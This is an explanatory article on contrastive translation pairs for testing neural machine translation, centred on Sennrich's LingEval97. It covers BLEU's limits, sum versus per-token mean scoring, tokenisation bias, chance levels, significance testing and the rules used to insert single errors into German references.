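# Contrastive translation pairs: testing neural machine translation for specific errors by comparing probabilities

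## What problem were contrastive translation pairs made to solve?

A contrastive translation pair is a test item for machine translation. It consists of a correct translation of a sentence, usually by a human translator, and a copy of that translation with one deliberate error. For example, if an English sentence contains "that the plan will be approved", a correct German translation could contain "dass der Plan verabschiedet wird", and the altered copy would contain "dass der Plan verabschiedet werden". The copy is wrong because the plural verb *werden* doesn't agree with the singular subject *der Plan*, roughly like "the plan have failed" in English.

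A tester gives a translation system the English sentence with each German version and records the probability the system assigns to each version. The system passes if it assigns a higher probability to the correct version (the reference translation) than to the altered one (the contrastive translation). The share of passes over thousands of pairs with the same kind of error measures how well the system handles that one thing, here subject-verb agreement. *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?* (Sennrich, 2016) brought this method to machine translation, and the pair about the plan is one of its examples. Rico Sennrich published the paper at a computational linguistics conference in Valencia in April 2017.

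### Scoring a translation and writing one

A neural machine translation (NMT) system is a neural network that produces a translation one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word, or a single character. *A Character-Level Decoder without Explicit Segmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (Chung, Cho and Bengio, 2016) describes the usual design of the period. An encoder turns the source sentence into a series of numerical vectors. A decoder then uses those vectors and the preceding tokens of the translation to compute a probability for every possible next token. One system that Sennrich trained computed probabilities for 91,000 words and word pieces at each step, while another, which wrote in characters, had a vocabulary of 302.

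After the German words "dass der Plan verabschiedet", a good system might give *wird* a probability of 0.6 and *werden* 0.02 (invented figures). The probability of the whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, though in practice programs add logarithms, which is equivalent. The system need not have produced the tokens itself, so a tester can feed in any German sentence, token by token, and record the probability the system gives to each token that comes next.

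Contrastive pairs require a system that can score a translation it is given, which the older phrase-based systems mostly could not do. They assembled translations from stored pairs of phrases and could not score a sentence they had no way to build. Sennrich points out that this was often true of the human translator's version.

In ordinary use, the system isn't given a German translation and has to find a probable one itself. It can't try every possibility, because a vocabulary of 91,000 tokens already allows more than eight billion two-token sequences. Instead it uses beam search, which keeps a small number of the most probable partial translations, extends each by one token, keeps only the best results, and repeats until the sentences end. Sennrich's systems kept 12 or 20 candidates at a time. The user sees the most probable translation the search finds, called the 1-best translation. Because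 the search drops candidates early, this may not be the most probable translation overall.

### What BLEU counts

Evaluation normally starts from the 1-best translations, and the standard metric in 2016 was BLEU, introduced in 2002. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation. It calculates the share of single words in the system's output that also occur in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It pools the counts over a whole test set and combines the four shares into one number, with a penalty for output that is too short.

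The example about the plan shows the problem. The counts below compare the ungrammatical version, and a good translation that uses another German word for "approved", with the reference "dass der Plan verabschiedet wird".

| Output | Single words | Two-word sequences | Three-word | Four-word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dass der Plan verabschiedet werden (wrong verb form) | 4 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
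| dass der Plan genehmigt wird (correct) | 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

A wrong translation can overlap more with the reference than a correct one. A synonym in the middle of a clause removes more matches than an incorrect verb at the end, and real translations contain many harmless synonyms.

The size of test sets makes this worse. One wrong word spoils at most ten sequences (one single word, two pairs, three triples and four quadruples), while a test set of 3,000 sentences with 25 words each contains about 280,000. A system could get a hundred verbs wrong and lose only about a third of one percent of its possible matches, too little to notice among the other differences between two systems. Popescu-Belis (2019) remarks in *Context in Neural Machine Translation*, a review of work from these years, that nobody quite knew what a small gain in BLEU meant for the quality a reader perceives.

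Negation is the worst case, since one word or prefix can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Sennrich gives the example of an English phrase about uncertain timing. The correct German word is *unsicher*, but dropping its two-letter prefix leaves *sicher* ("certain"), which means the opposite. Sennrich suspected that string-matching metrics underrate this kind of error more than any other.

Strong systems do make such errors. In *It's not a Non-Issue*, Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) examined entries to the 2018 and 2019 editions of WMT, the yearly machine translation competition. One Turkish sentence has the human translation "Don't run for public office, if you can't take heat from voters." The best Turkish–English system of 2018 left out the negation and produced "you're a candidate for state duty". Negation is also less common in test sets than in other text, appearing in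 9.6 to 20 percent of the test sentences that Hossain and colleagues checked, against 23 to 30 percent of sentences in online reviews, books and conversations.

Better raters don't solve the problem, because part of it comes from averaging. Hossain and colleagues also ranked the competing systems by human quality ratings, once on all sentences and once on only the negated ones. For Chinese to English, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.495, where 1 would mean the same order. A single overall score, even from human raters, can put a system near the top that does noticeably worse on negated sentences.

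### Reading the output by hand

The obvious remedy is to have people classify the mistakes in translations. Fancellu and Webber did this for the older statistical systems in *Translating Negation*, sorting errors by whether the system had deleted, inserted or misplaced part of the negation. Popescu-Belis lists several similar studies that compared neural systems with their phrase-based predecessors. In one of them, Bentivogli and colleagues had professional translators correct the output of several English–German systems, then used a program to classify the corrections. The neural system made about 20 percent fewer mistakes in word choice and word form, and up to 50 percent fewer in word order.

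Manual annotation gives far more detail than a BLEU score, but it is slow, and the samples stay small. The hand annotations in Popescu-Belis's review cover between 100 and 267 sentences per language pair. The labels also apply only to the outputs that were annotated, so annotators have to start again for each new system. Errors are also hard to count in freely generated translations, because some outputs lack the feature being studied, such as a verb when the annotator is checking verb agreement.

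Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017), in *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, dealt with this untidiness by writing their own test sentences. Their paper came out some months after Sennrich's, which it cites, and offers an alternative to contrastive pairs in response to the same complaint about BLEU. They wrote 108 short English sentences for translation into French, each testing one structural difference between the languages. For example, in "The repeated calls from his mother should have alerted us," the French verb has to agree with the plural "calls", although the singular "mother" comes between them. To keep rare vocabulary from interfering, they used words that occurred at least 100 times in the training data, with two exceptions.

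Three bilingual native speakers of French answered one yes/no question about each output, in this case whether the subject and verb agreed. An output could pass even if the rest of the sentence was bad or differed from the reference. For example, one system translated "should have alerted us" with a different French construction from the reference and passed because its agreement was correct. All three judges gave the same answer for 89 percent of the outputs.

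The researchers tested two phrase-based systems, a neural system they had trained themselves, and Google's neural system. The better phrase-based system scored 2.3 BLEU points higher than the other and got 32 percent of the challenge sentences right, against 31 percent. The researchers' neural system scored only 0.4 BLEU points higher than the better phrase-based system but got 53 percent of the challenge sentences right, and Google's got 68 percent. No system correctly translated "John misses Mary", which becomes "Mary manque à John" in French, with the two names swapped.

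So BLEU could miss a gap of 21 points on sentences that a French speaker would call elementary. Isabelle and colleagues acknowledged that human judging does not scale to large sets and can't be repeated without native speakers, and that writing the sentences takes thorough knowledge of how the two languages differ. They hoped that someone would find an automatic way to get similar scores.

### Comparing probabilities in one language

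An automatic procedure already existed for language models, which assign probabilities to text in a single language without a source sentence. A researcher can give the model a correct sentence and a corrupted one and compare their probabilities.

*A Joint Dependency Model of Morphological and Syntactic Structure* (Sennrich and Haddow, 2015), a paper on statistical machine translation from English into German, includes such a comparison as a side experiment. It tested long German compound nouns, whose gender depends only on their last part. *Handgepäck* (hand luggage) is neuter and takes the article *ein*, but *Handgepäckgebühr* (hand luggage fee) is feminine, because *Gebühr* is, and takes *eine*. For 200 rare compounds, Sennrich and Haddow changed the gender of the article and checked whether a language model gave the original sentence a higher probability than the altered one. A conventional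 model that uses five words at a time did so in 70 percent of cases, where chance would give 50 percent. A model based on grammatical structure did so in 57.5 percent of cases when it treated each compound as one word, and in 96.5 percent when the compounds were split into parts with their internal structure marked.

The following year, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) asked a similar question about neural language models and English verbs in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. (An LSTM is a network that reads text word by word and keeps a memory of earlier words.) For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give more probability to *are* than to *is*. They took sentences from Wikipedia and compared the probabilities of the singular and plural forms of the verb in each one.

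Their language model chose wrongly in only 6.78 percent of cases, but most of the sentences were easy, with the subject right next to the verb. A network given only the nouns and trained on this one task got about 95 percent right. On the hardest sentences, where several nouns of the opposite number came between subject and verb, the language model did worse than chance. A far larger model from Google chose wrongly 28.5 percent of the time after a single misleading noun.

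Later results were more favorable to language models. The review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) describes networks that learned a good deal of long-distance agreement in four languages just by predicting the next word. The procedure remained valid, as did the reason for choosing test sentences by difficulty rather than taking them as they occur.

Sennrich cited both papers as precedents. Moving to translation changed which errors one can test. For example, *sicher* and *unsicher* both make good German, so the German alone gives a language model no basis for choosing between them. A translation system also has the English sentence, which determines which word is wrong.

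### The question about characters

Sennrich had a particular dispute in mind, over whether NMT systems should write in characters or in larger units. Most systems in 2016 wrote in words and pieces of words, which they got by byte-pair encoding (BPE), a procedure that breaks rare words into frequent fragments. Chung and colleagues proposed, with good reason, that the decoder write one character at a time instead. A system that works in whole words treats "run", "runs", "ran" and "running" as four unrelated items, and it cannot handle a word that was not in its training data. A system that writes in characters can in principle spell any word.

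The worry was that character-level systems might not write grammatical sentences, because they have to keep track of much longer sequences. A translation contains roughly five to ten times as many characters as word-sized tokens. In the example about the plan, one word separates *Plan* from the verb that must agree with it. For a character-level system the gap is fifteen characters, counting the spaces, and German can put the verb much further away than that.

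Chung and colleagues plotted BLEU against the length of the source sentence and found no significant difference between the two kinds of decoder, even on long sentences. They concluded that the worry about coherence was mistaken. Their conclusion might be true, but Sennrich did not accept the evidence for it. BLEU compares sequences of at most four words, so a good score on a long sentence is very weak evidence that a verb agrees with a subject fifteen words earlier.

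Sennrich used contrastive translation pairs to find differences between translation systems that their BLEU scores did not show. Sennrich trained three English–German systems: one that read and wrote word pieces, one that read word pieces and wrote characters, and one that read and wrote characters. Their BLEU scores on the 2016 WMT test set were 26.7, 26.0 and 26.2, too close to settle which was better. The contrastive pairs showed that the systems that wrote characters were better with unfamiliar names and worse at grammatical agreement.

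Sennrich claimed that contrastive pairs are easy to create for any type of error, in a way that is "model-agnostic, automatic and reproducible". The method is automatic because one program made about 97,000 pairs from 22,191 existing test sentences by applying simple rules, and another compares the scores, so nobody has to read any output. Two laboratories that test the same system on the same pairs should therefore get the same figure, which would be difficult for two teams of annotators. The method is model-agnostic because it needs only an NMT system's scores, whatever the design of the network and whether it writes in words or in characters. Sennrich also expected the approach to work for other language pairs and other kinds of error, since what changes from one test to the next is the rule for introducing an error into the reference translation.

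## How does a model's probability become a pass or a fail?

Two formulas for scoring a translation are in common use, and they can give opposite verdicts on the same contrastive pair.

### The two formulas

Call the source sentence X and the translation Y, with tokens y₁ to yₙ. The first formula adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens:

sum = log p(y₁ | X) + log p(y₂ | X, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | X, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

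Here p(y₂ | X, y₁) means the probability of the second token, given the source sentence and the first token. The last token, yₙ, marks the end of the translation. The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, so adding a token never raises the sum, and a score closer to zero means a more probable translation. With natural logarithms, a difference of 1 between two sums means one translation is about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

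The second formula divides the sum by the number of tokens:

mean = sum / n

Tests of language models in a single language have mostly used the sum of the token log-probabilities. Sennrich used the mean for translation, as did Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*. Every extra token lowers the sum, so a system that ranked candidate translations by it would tend to favour short ones. Sennrich's systems therefore divided the sum by length when choosing their output, and he scored the test pairs the same way.

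Scoring a supplied translation is called forced decoding. After the deliberate error, the system predicts the rest of the sentence as if it had produced the error itself.

### Why the beginning of the sentence cancels

In the example about the plan, the reference ends in *wird* and the contrastive translation ends in *werden*. If every word is one token, each version has six tokens, including the end marker. The log-probabilities below are invented.

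| Version | dass der Plan verabschiedet | Verb | End marker | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (*wird*) | −4.0 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −4.6 |
| Contrastive (*werden*) | −4.0 | −2.3 | −0.2 | −6.5 |

The first four words are the same in both versions and follow the same English sentence, so they get the same probabilities. Their contribution of −4.0 to each sum cancels when the tester subtracts one sum from the other. The reference's sum is higher by 1.9, of which 1.8 comes from the verb and 0.1 from the end marker. Since e^1.9 is about 6.7, the system gives the reference about 6.7 times the probability of the other version, and the system passes. The means, −0.77 and −1.08, give the same result, as they always do when both versions have the same number of tokens.

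For any substitution of one token for another, the difference between the sums is therefore

[log p(right token) − log p(wrong token)] + [the difference over all later tokens]

The second bracket is small in this example because only the end marker follows the verb. It can matter more when the error comes early. One of Sennrich's references puts the object first, as in "Die besten Gelegenheiten in Hälfte eins hatte Robert Lewandowski", literally "The best chances in half one had Robert Lewandowski." The contrastive version has the plural verb *hatten*. The German before the verb is a plural noun phrase that looks like a subject, so *hatten* is a natural continuation. At that point, only the English sentence shows that a single player had the chances. A system that wrongly prefers *hatten* at the verb could still score the correct sentence higher overall, if it gives the name a low enough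 probability after *hatten*. One of Sennrich's systems scored the plural version higher, but a score for the whole sentence doesn't show whether it went wrong at the verb or at the name.

Comparing two versions of the same sentence also removes most of the effect of its subject matter. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) treat a sentence's probability as the product of two factors, how likely anyone is to express its message and whether the sentence expresses it grammatically. GPT-2, an early language model, gave the correct sentence "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the incorrect "The moon emerge", presumably because people write about one moon far more often than about several. No fixed threshold would reliably separate correct from incorrect sentences, but a comparison can work if both sentences carry nearly the same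 message. Hu and colleagues tested this account's predictions on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese.

A translation system starts with an advantage here, since the source sentence already fixes the message.

### When the two versions differ in length

Many errors add or remove tokens, so the result can depend on whether the test sums or averages token log-probabilities. In an invented example, a ten-token reference has a sum of −12.0, and a nine-token version without its negation has −11.7. The shorter version has the higher sum, so the model fails. The means are −1.2 for the reference and −1.3 for the shorter version, so the model passes if the test compares means.

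Comparing means lets the longer version score better even if its summed negative log-probability is higher, by up to the reference's average per token for each extra token. That average is 1.2 in this example, so leaving out one token has to lower the sum by more than 1.2 for the shorter version to score better. Leaving out the negation lowered it by only 0.3, so the reference has the better mean.

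The allowance has the opposite effect when the error adds a word. If an eleven-token version with a superfluous word has a sum of −13.0, the reference passes on the sum but fails on the mean, because −13.0 divided by 11 is −1.18, slightly higher than the reference's −1.2. Compared with the sum, the mean therefore makes omissions easier for a system to pass and additions harder.

When the two translations differ in length, averaging log-probabilities over tokens no longer completely cancels the effect of their shared beginning. The beginning affects the average negative log-probability per token, and so how much more total negative log-probability the longer translation can have and still score better. An unusual phrase at the start of a sentence can therefore influence whether the system passes a test of a negation near the end.

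However, a translation that omits content can still have a higher mean log-probability than the reference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reference has 20 tokens. The log-probabilities of the 12 tokens in its first clause sum to −12.0, and those of the 8 tokens in its second clause, including the end marker, sum to −16.0 because the clause contains rare words. The total is −28.0 and the mean is −1.4. The contrastive translation stops after the first clause, so it has 13 tokens, and the only penalty for the missing clause is on the early end marker. If that marker's log-probability is above −6.2, the contrastive translation has the higher mean.

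The reference has the higher mean only if the system gives that early end marker a log-probability below −6.2, a probability of about 0.2 percent. If the second clause had averaged a log-probability of −1.0 per token, like the first, any probability below 37 percent would have been enough. Omitting a clause whose tokens have low probabilities can raise the mean of the remaining tokens. For the reference to have the higher sum, the early end marker would need a probability below about one in nine million.

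Vamvas and Sennrich ran such a test, using the mean. They deleted a clause from each human reference, for instance the question after a colon in a German sentence. Their large English–German systems passed on 75.5 percent of these pairs, but on 94.0 percent of pairs in which they had deleted the negative prefix *un-*. The lower figure probably reflects both the scoring rule and real weaknesses in the systems, since translation systems sometimes leave out clauses.

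### How the splitting of words affects the score

The number of tokens in a sentence depends partly on the translation system. For a system that writes characters, *werden* is two tokens longer than *wird*. A system that writes word pieces may treat each verb as a single token, or split one and not the other. The difference in length between the two translations in a pair can therefore vary from system to system.

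*Token-length Bias in Minimal-pair Paradigm Datasets* (Ueda, Mita and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of token length on English language models. One pair contrasts "That ice vaporized" with the incorrect "That ice resembles". Each sentence has three words, but GPT-2 splits *vaporized* into two pieces. The log-probabilities summed to −36.0 for the correct sentence and −34.5 for the incorrect one, so the model failed this pair.

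One group of pairs tests whether the noun after "by" in a passive sentence can be a living agent. On these pairs, GPT-2 chose the correct sentence 73.6 percent of the time when both sentences had the same number of tokens, 32.7 percent when the correct sentence was longer, and 95.7 percent when it was shorter.

Ueda and colleagues found that dividing by length replaced the bias towards short sentences with one towards long ones, because the resulting mean tended to be higher for longer sentences. A gentler length penalty gave fairly steady results on two of their three collections but not on the third.

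They concluded that both sentences of a pair should have the same number of tokens, and wrote a program that keeps replacing the changed word until they do. In one category, the gap between the best and worst of four models then shrank from 16.4 points to about 7, and the model that had come last no longer did. But testers have to rebuild the pairs whenever they add a model with a different vocabulary, so results from different studies are no longer directly comparable. The method also suits invented sentences better than translations, where a tester who wants to give *Plan* a plural verb can only use *werden*.

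Equal token counts may not be enough either. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much a word gains from having its own entry in a model's vocabulary. Vocabularies are built by adding pieces in ranked order up to a fixed size, so the study compares pieces that just made the cut with pieces that just missed it.

In models with 850 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), having its own entry in the vocabulary raised a word's log-probability by about 1, which multiplies its probability by 2.7. In models with under 100 million parameters, the effect reached a factor of about 17. If the correct verb form is split and the wrong one is a single token, the reference is at a disadvantage of about that size. For comparison, the whole lead in the example about the plan was 1.9. Lesci and colleagues studied language models,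 so the effect may differ in size in translation systems.

Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026) show how much the choice of formula can matter. In *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, they scored 1,444 Ukrainian sentence pairs with 19 language models, using both formulas. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Type of error | Pairs | Sum | Mean per token |
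|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 300 | 95.1 | 88.6 |
| Adjective agreement | 300 | 86.9 | 82.2 |
| Numeral and noun | 300 | 84.5 | 83.9 |
| Case required by a verb | 60 | 76.8 | 66.4 |
| Phrases copied from Russian | 184 | 77.3 | 64.9 |
| Form of a name used to address someone | 300 | 15.3 | 32.3 |

The formulas can disagree only on pairs whose two sentences differ in token count, so those pairs account for every difference in the table. The clearest case is the last row, which tests the special form Ukrainian uses to address people, such as *Olezhe* for someone called Oleh. The correct forms are on average 0.46 tokens longer than the ordinary names. This puts them at a disadvantage on the sum, and the mean removes part of that disadvantage. For phrases copied from Russian, the wrong version is sometimes longer. For example, the incorrect phrase for "during the year" has three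 words and the correct one has two, so the mean helps the wrong version.

Length doesn't fully explain the low accuracy on names. Accuracy stayed far below 50 percent with both formulas, except that one model trained further on Ukrainian text reached 95.0 percent with the mean. The other models did give a higher probability to the ordinary form of the name.

A third formula, the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR), also corrects for how common the words are. It takes the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, subtracts the log-probability each token would have from its frequency alone, and divides by the number of tokens. When one token replaces another, SLOR compares how much the context has raised each one above its usual frequency. *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026), a set of Romanian sentence pairs, uses SLOR. Popa and colleagues cite a 2017 comparison in which it predicted people's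 ratings of sentences better than the other whole-sentence scores. Whether to use it for translation depends on what the test is meant to measure, because a system that writes a wrong word partly because the word is common has still made an error.

No scoring formula is neutral when the two translations differ in length. A tester can at least report both the sum and the mean, as Babarytskyi and colleagues did, and give separate results for pairs with equal token counts.

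### Scoring with a large language model

A large language model can score a translation in the same way. The tester writes a prompt that contains the English sentence and asks for a German translation, appends the reference, and adds up the log-probabilities of the German tokens, then repeats this with the contrastive translation after the same prompt. *How to Make the Most of LLMs’ Grammatical Knowledge* (2024) describes a related method for grammar, which inserts each sentence into a fixed template and computes the probability of the complete text.

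Everything before the first difference cancels here too. A chat model might normally begin with "Here is the translation", which would make any German first word improbable. This lowers the sums for both versions by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same.

If the score is a mean, including the prompt's tokens changes the average log-probability per token, and with it the result for some pairs of unequal length. The tester should therefore average over only the German tokens and the marker that ends the model's answer, in both versions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) asks the model to choose between two numbered translations, which is a different test.

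### Accuracy and chance

Contrastive accuracy is the percentage of test items in which the reference scores higher than every contrastive translation. A system that scored at random would pass half the time with one contrastive translation per item, a third of the time with two, and 1/(k + 1) of the time with k.

Tang, Müller and colleagues (2018), in *Why Self-Attention?*, used ContraWSD, a test set for words with more than one meaning that has several wrong versions per item. For example, the German word *Schlange* can mean a snake or a line of people. Where "line" is correct, the contrastive translations have "snake" or "serpent", and the system passes only if it scores the version with "line" higher than all of them. The German–English part has 7,200 items with an average of 3.5 wrong versions each, and the German–French part has 6,700 items with an average of 2.2. Random scoring would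 pass at least 22 percent of the German–English items and 31 percent of the German–French ones.

An accuracy of 80 percent is therefore 60 percent of the way from chance to a perfect score when there is one wrong version, and 70 percent when there are two. Adding more wrong versions can also make up for ones that are easy to reject. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) describes a test that replaces the right word with words drawn at random from a list. Random replacements can be implausible, so the researchers set the number of wrong versions to keep the test difficult.

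A system that usually scores the wrong form higher does worse than chance, as the Ukrainian models did with names. An accuracy of 15 percent shows that the system distinguishes the two forms, while 50 percent may mean that it doesn't.

### What the margin adds

A narrow pass counts as much as a pass by a factor of a thousand. In one of Sennrich's examples, the German for "which is not the same level" should end in the singular *hat*, and the contrastive version has the plural *haben*. The character-based system gave the reference an average negative log-probability of 0.149 per character and the contrastive version 0.137, where lower is better. Over a sentence of about 90 characters, this small gap makes the wrong version roughly twice as probable. That is a narrow failure compared with the factor of 6.7 in the example about the plan.

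The size of the margin is informative. Hu and colleagues predicted that pairs with a larger gap in log-probability would also have a larger gap in how acceptable people find the two sentences, and their data supported this. A tester can keep that information by calculating the reference's share of the pair's total probability, p(reference) / [p(reference) + p(contrastive)]. The share is 0.87 in the example about the plan, and 0.50 when the two probabilities are equal.

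*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of testing language models, shows how rounding such shares to pass or fail can affect results. If the shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding triples their variance, from 1/12 to 1/4, so a tester needs about three times as many items for the same precision. Rounding can also shift the average. If the shares are spread evenly between one third and 1, they average 67 percent, but 75 percent of the items pass.

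Pass or fail has an advantage for comparing systems because, as Vamvas and Sennrich warn, differences in score are not necessarily comparable between models. One system may spread its probability over many words while another concentrates it on a few, so their margins differ even if they rank every pair the same way. Accuracy depends only on the ranking, so it makes sense to report it as the main result, with the distribution of margins beside it, especially how many are close to zero.

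### Comparing two systems

Suppose system A passes 91.0 percent of 1,000 items and system B passes 89.5 percent. Whether the 1.5-point gap could be due to chance depends on how often the two systems disagree on an item. Both invented cases below fit those percentages.

| | Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 865 | 45 | 30 | 60 |
| Case 2 | 890 | 20 | 5 | 85 |

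The items on which the systems agree don't help to tell them apart. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other two counts. If b is the number of items that only A passes and c the number that only B passes, the statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

In case 1 this gives 14² / 75, or 2.6, and in case 2 it gives 14² / 25, or 7.8. The usual threshold for significance at the 5 percent level is 3.84, so the difference is significant only in case 2.

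When there are few disagreements, an exact version of the test is safer. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, uses this version. If the two systems were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as the 20 to 5 in case 2 would happen about 0.4 percent of the time.

A tester who compared the two percentages as if they came from different sets of items would find no significant difference in either case. Miller therefore recommends paired comparisons. Many of the same items are usually hard for both systems, and comparing the systems item by item removes that shared difficulty from the calculation.

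McNemar's test assumes that the items are independent, but in contrastive test sets they often aren't. Sennrich's test set has more than four pairs per source sentence on average. ContraWSD has 7,200 German–English items but covers only 84 word senses. A system that confuses the two meanings of *Schlange* once will probably do it again.

Miller's remedy is to calculate the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty, from groups of related items. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, this made the standard error about three times as large. For contrastive pairs, each group would contain the pairs that share a source sentence or an ambiguous word. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this approach from two models to several.

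In a large test set, a difference between two systems can be statistically significant even though no reader would notice it. Sennrich's test set has 35,105 pairs for subject-verb agreement, so even a fraction of a point can be significant. Testing many error types also produces false alarms. If two equally good systems take 13 independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one significant result is about 49 percent.

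Even a sound test compares only two particular trained systems. Vamvas and Sennrich trained the same large model design three times, changing only the random starting values. Across the three runs, accuracy on the pairs with a missing clause had a standard deviation of 3.7 points. To show that one design is better than another, a researcher has to train each several times and compare the groups.

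## How is a correct translation altered to contain exactly one error?

A pass or a fail is informative only if the reference translation is correct and the altered version contains only the intended error. Isabelle and colleagues could ensure this because they wrote their 108 sentences by hand. Sennrich created his set, LingEval97, with a program that relied on language-processing tools. These tools make mistakes, so the program's editing rules had to allow for them.

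### One sentence, step by step

The 22,191 source sentences and their German translations came from the test sets of the WMT competitions of 2009 to 2016. One source sentence is "Prague Stock Market falls to minus by the end of the trading day", with the reference "Die Prager Börse stürzt gegen Geschäftsschluss ins Minus."

The program had three sources of information about the German text. A parser, which works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, can identify *Börse* (stock market) as the subject of *stürzt* (plunges) and *die* as its article. A morphological analyser lists the possible readings of a word form and can produce other forms of the same word, such as the plural *stürzen* for the singular *stürzt*. The training corpus shows which words and word combinations occur in ordinary German and how often.

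Each rule looks for one construction, makes one change and copies the rest of the reference unaltered. The sentence about the stock market gave three pairs, with these altered versions:

- *Der Prager Börse stürzt gegen Geschäftsschluss ins Minus.* The article has the wrong gender.
- *Die Prager Börse stürzen gegen Geschäftsschluss ins Minus.* The verb is plural.
- *Die Prager Börse stürzt gegen Geschäftsschluss nicht ins Minus.* The market no longer falls into the red.

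The program also recorded how far apart the words involved in the error are. Here the article and its noun are two words apart, and the noun and the verb are next to each other. For errors in content words, it recorded how often the word occurs in the training data. For subject and verb, it used the count of the rarer word, which is 286 in this example.

These annotations matter because ordinary news sentences are mostly easy. According to Sennrich's documentation for *LingEval97* (2017), 66,838 pairs are annotated with the distance between two words. The words are adjacent in 55 percent of those pairs and more than 15 words apart in only 844. The dispute over character-level systems was about long distances, and an average over all the pairs would have hidden the results for those distances. A tester can use the annotations to report results separately for the distant pairs, or for the 7,688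 pairs that involve a word absent from the training data.

### The edits

LingEval97 has 97,408 pairs in 13 categories. The table groups the six negation edits into two rows.

| Error type | Change to the German reference | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase agreement | another gender for a singular definite article | 21,813 |
| Subject-verb agreement | plural verb for singular, or the reverse | 35,105 |
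| Separable verb particle | a particle that never occurs with this verb | 2,450 |
| Negation added | *nicht* inserted (1,297), *ein* to *kein* (10,219), *un-* added (11,244) | 22,760 |
| Negation removed | *nicht* deleted (2,919), *kein* to *ein* (538), *un-* deleted (586) | 4,043 |
| Unseen names | two neighbouring letters swapped | 3,490 |
| Verb after *sie* | plural verb for singular, or the reverse | 2,520 |
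| Auxiliary verb | *haben* (have) for *sein* (be), or the reverse | 4,950 |
| Unseen compounds | first two parts swapped | 277 |

The main results table in Sennrich's paper covers only the first six rows, which total 89,661 pairs. These rows represent the five phenomena the paper concentrates on, with negation split into two.

**Noun phrase agreement.** Every German noun is masculine, feminine or neuter, and its article has to match it in gender, number and case (the form that marks a noun's role in the sentence). The program picks a singular definite article and randomly changes its gender. For example, *des amerikanischen Kongresses* ("of the American Congress") becomes *der amerikanischen Kongresses*, with a feminine article. The program skips plurals because German plural articles are the same for all three genders.

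The **subject-verb agreement** edit changes the number of the verb, turning *wird* into *werden* in the example about the plan. If the parser picks the wrong noun as the subject, the recorded distance will be wrong, but the altered verb should still disagree with the real subject.

**Separable verb particles.** Many German verbs split in two, and the second part, the particle, can come at the far end of the clause. The program replaces the particle with one that never occurs with that verb in the training data. For example, it changes *er ruht sich aus* ("he is resting", from *ausruhen*, "to rest") to *er ruht sich an*, but German has no verb *anruhen*.

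**Polarity.** The six edits in the table add or remove a negation. Deleting and swapping words is simple, but inserting *nicht* would produce gibberish in most positions, so the program looks for plausible ones by comparing the sentence with sequences of word classes in German text. Most news sentences are affirmative and offer far more articles to negate than negations to remove, so the set has 19 times as many changes from *ein* to *kein* as from *kein* to *ein*. A single average for polarity would mostly measure how well systems reject added negations, so Sennrich reported the two directions separately.

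**Names.** To test whether a system can copy an unfamiliar name, the program swaps two neighbouring letters in a name absent from the training data, so that *Senator Ensigns Büro* ("Senator Ensign's office") becomes *Senator Enisgns Büro*. Sennrich called this category transliteration, which means rewriting a name in another script, although English and German share an alphabet. He considered copying a useful stand-in for transliteration because the systems he tested handle both in the same way.

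The last two rows of the table apply the same idea to auxiliary verbs and compounds. Some German verbs form their past tense with *haben* and others with *sein*, and swapping the two would turn *er ist gegangen* ("he has gone") into *er hat gegangen*. The compound rule applies to words of at least three parts that are absent from the training data. It would reorder *Handgepäckgebühr* ("hand luggage fee") as *Gepäckhandgebühr*.

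### Leaving out the doubtful cases

The rules skip many sentences that they could have altered. For noun phrases, the program changes an article only where the case and number are unambiguous. In the stock market sentence, the feminine article *die* has the same form for a subject and a direct object, but the masculine article is *der* for a subject and *den* for a direct object. A program that treated *Börse* as an object would write *Den Prager Börse stürzt*, with the wrong gender and the wrong case. The case error is easier to notice from the neighbouring words, so a system could reject the sentence and pass the test without having learned the gender of *Börse*.

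The rule for verb particles allows only replacements that never occur with the verb in the training data. Otherwise, it could change *er kommt an* ("he arrives") to *er kommt um* ("he dies"), which is also correct German. But this restriction probably makes the errors easier to detect than real mistranslations, because a system that translates a verb wrongly may well choose another real verb.

Skipping a sentence to avoid a faulty pair is sensible in a set this large, because it removes only one item among thousands, while a faulty pair counts against every system tested on it. Faulty pairs also distort results more as systems improve. If 0.6 percent of the pairs are faulty, they hardly affect the result of a system that fails 10 percent of the pairs, but they may account for half the failures of a system that fails 1.2 percent.

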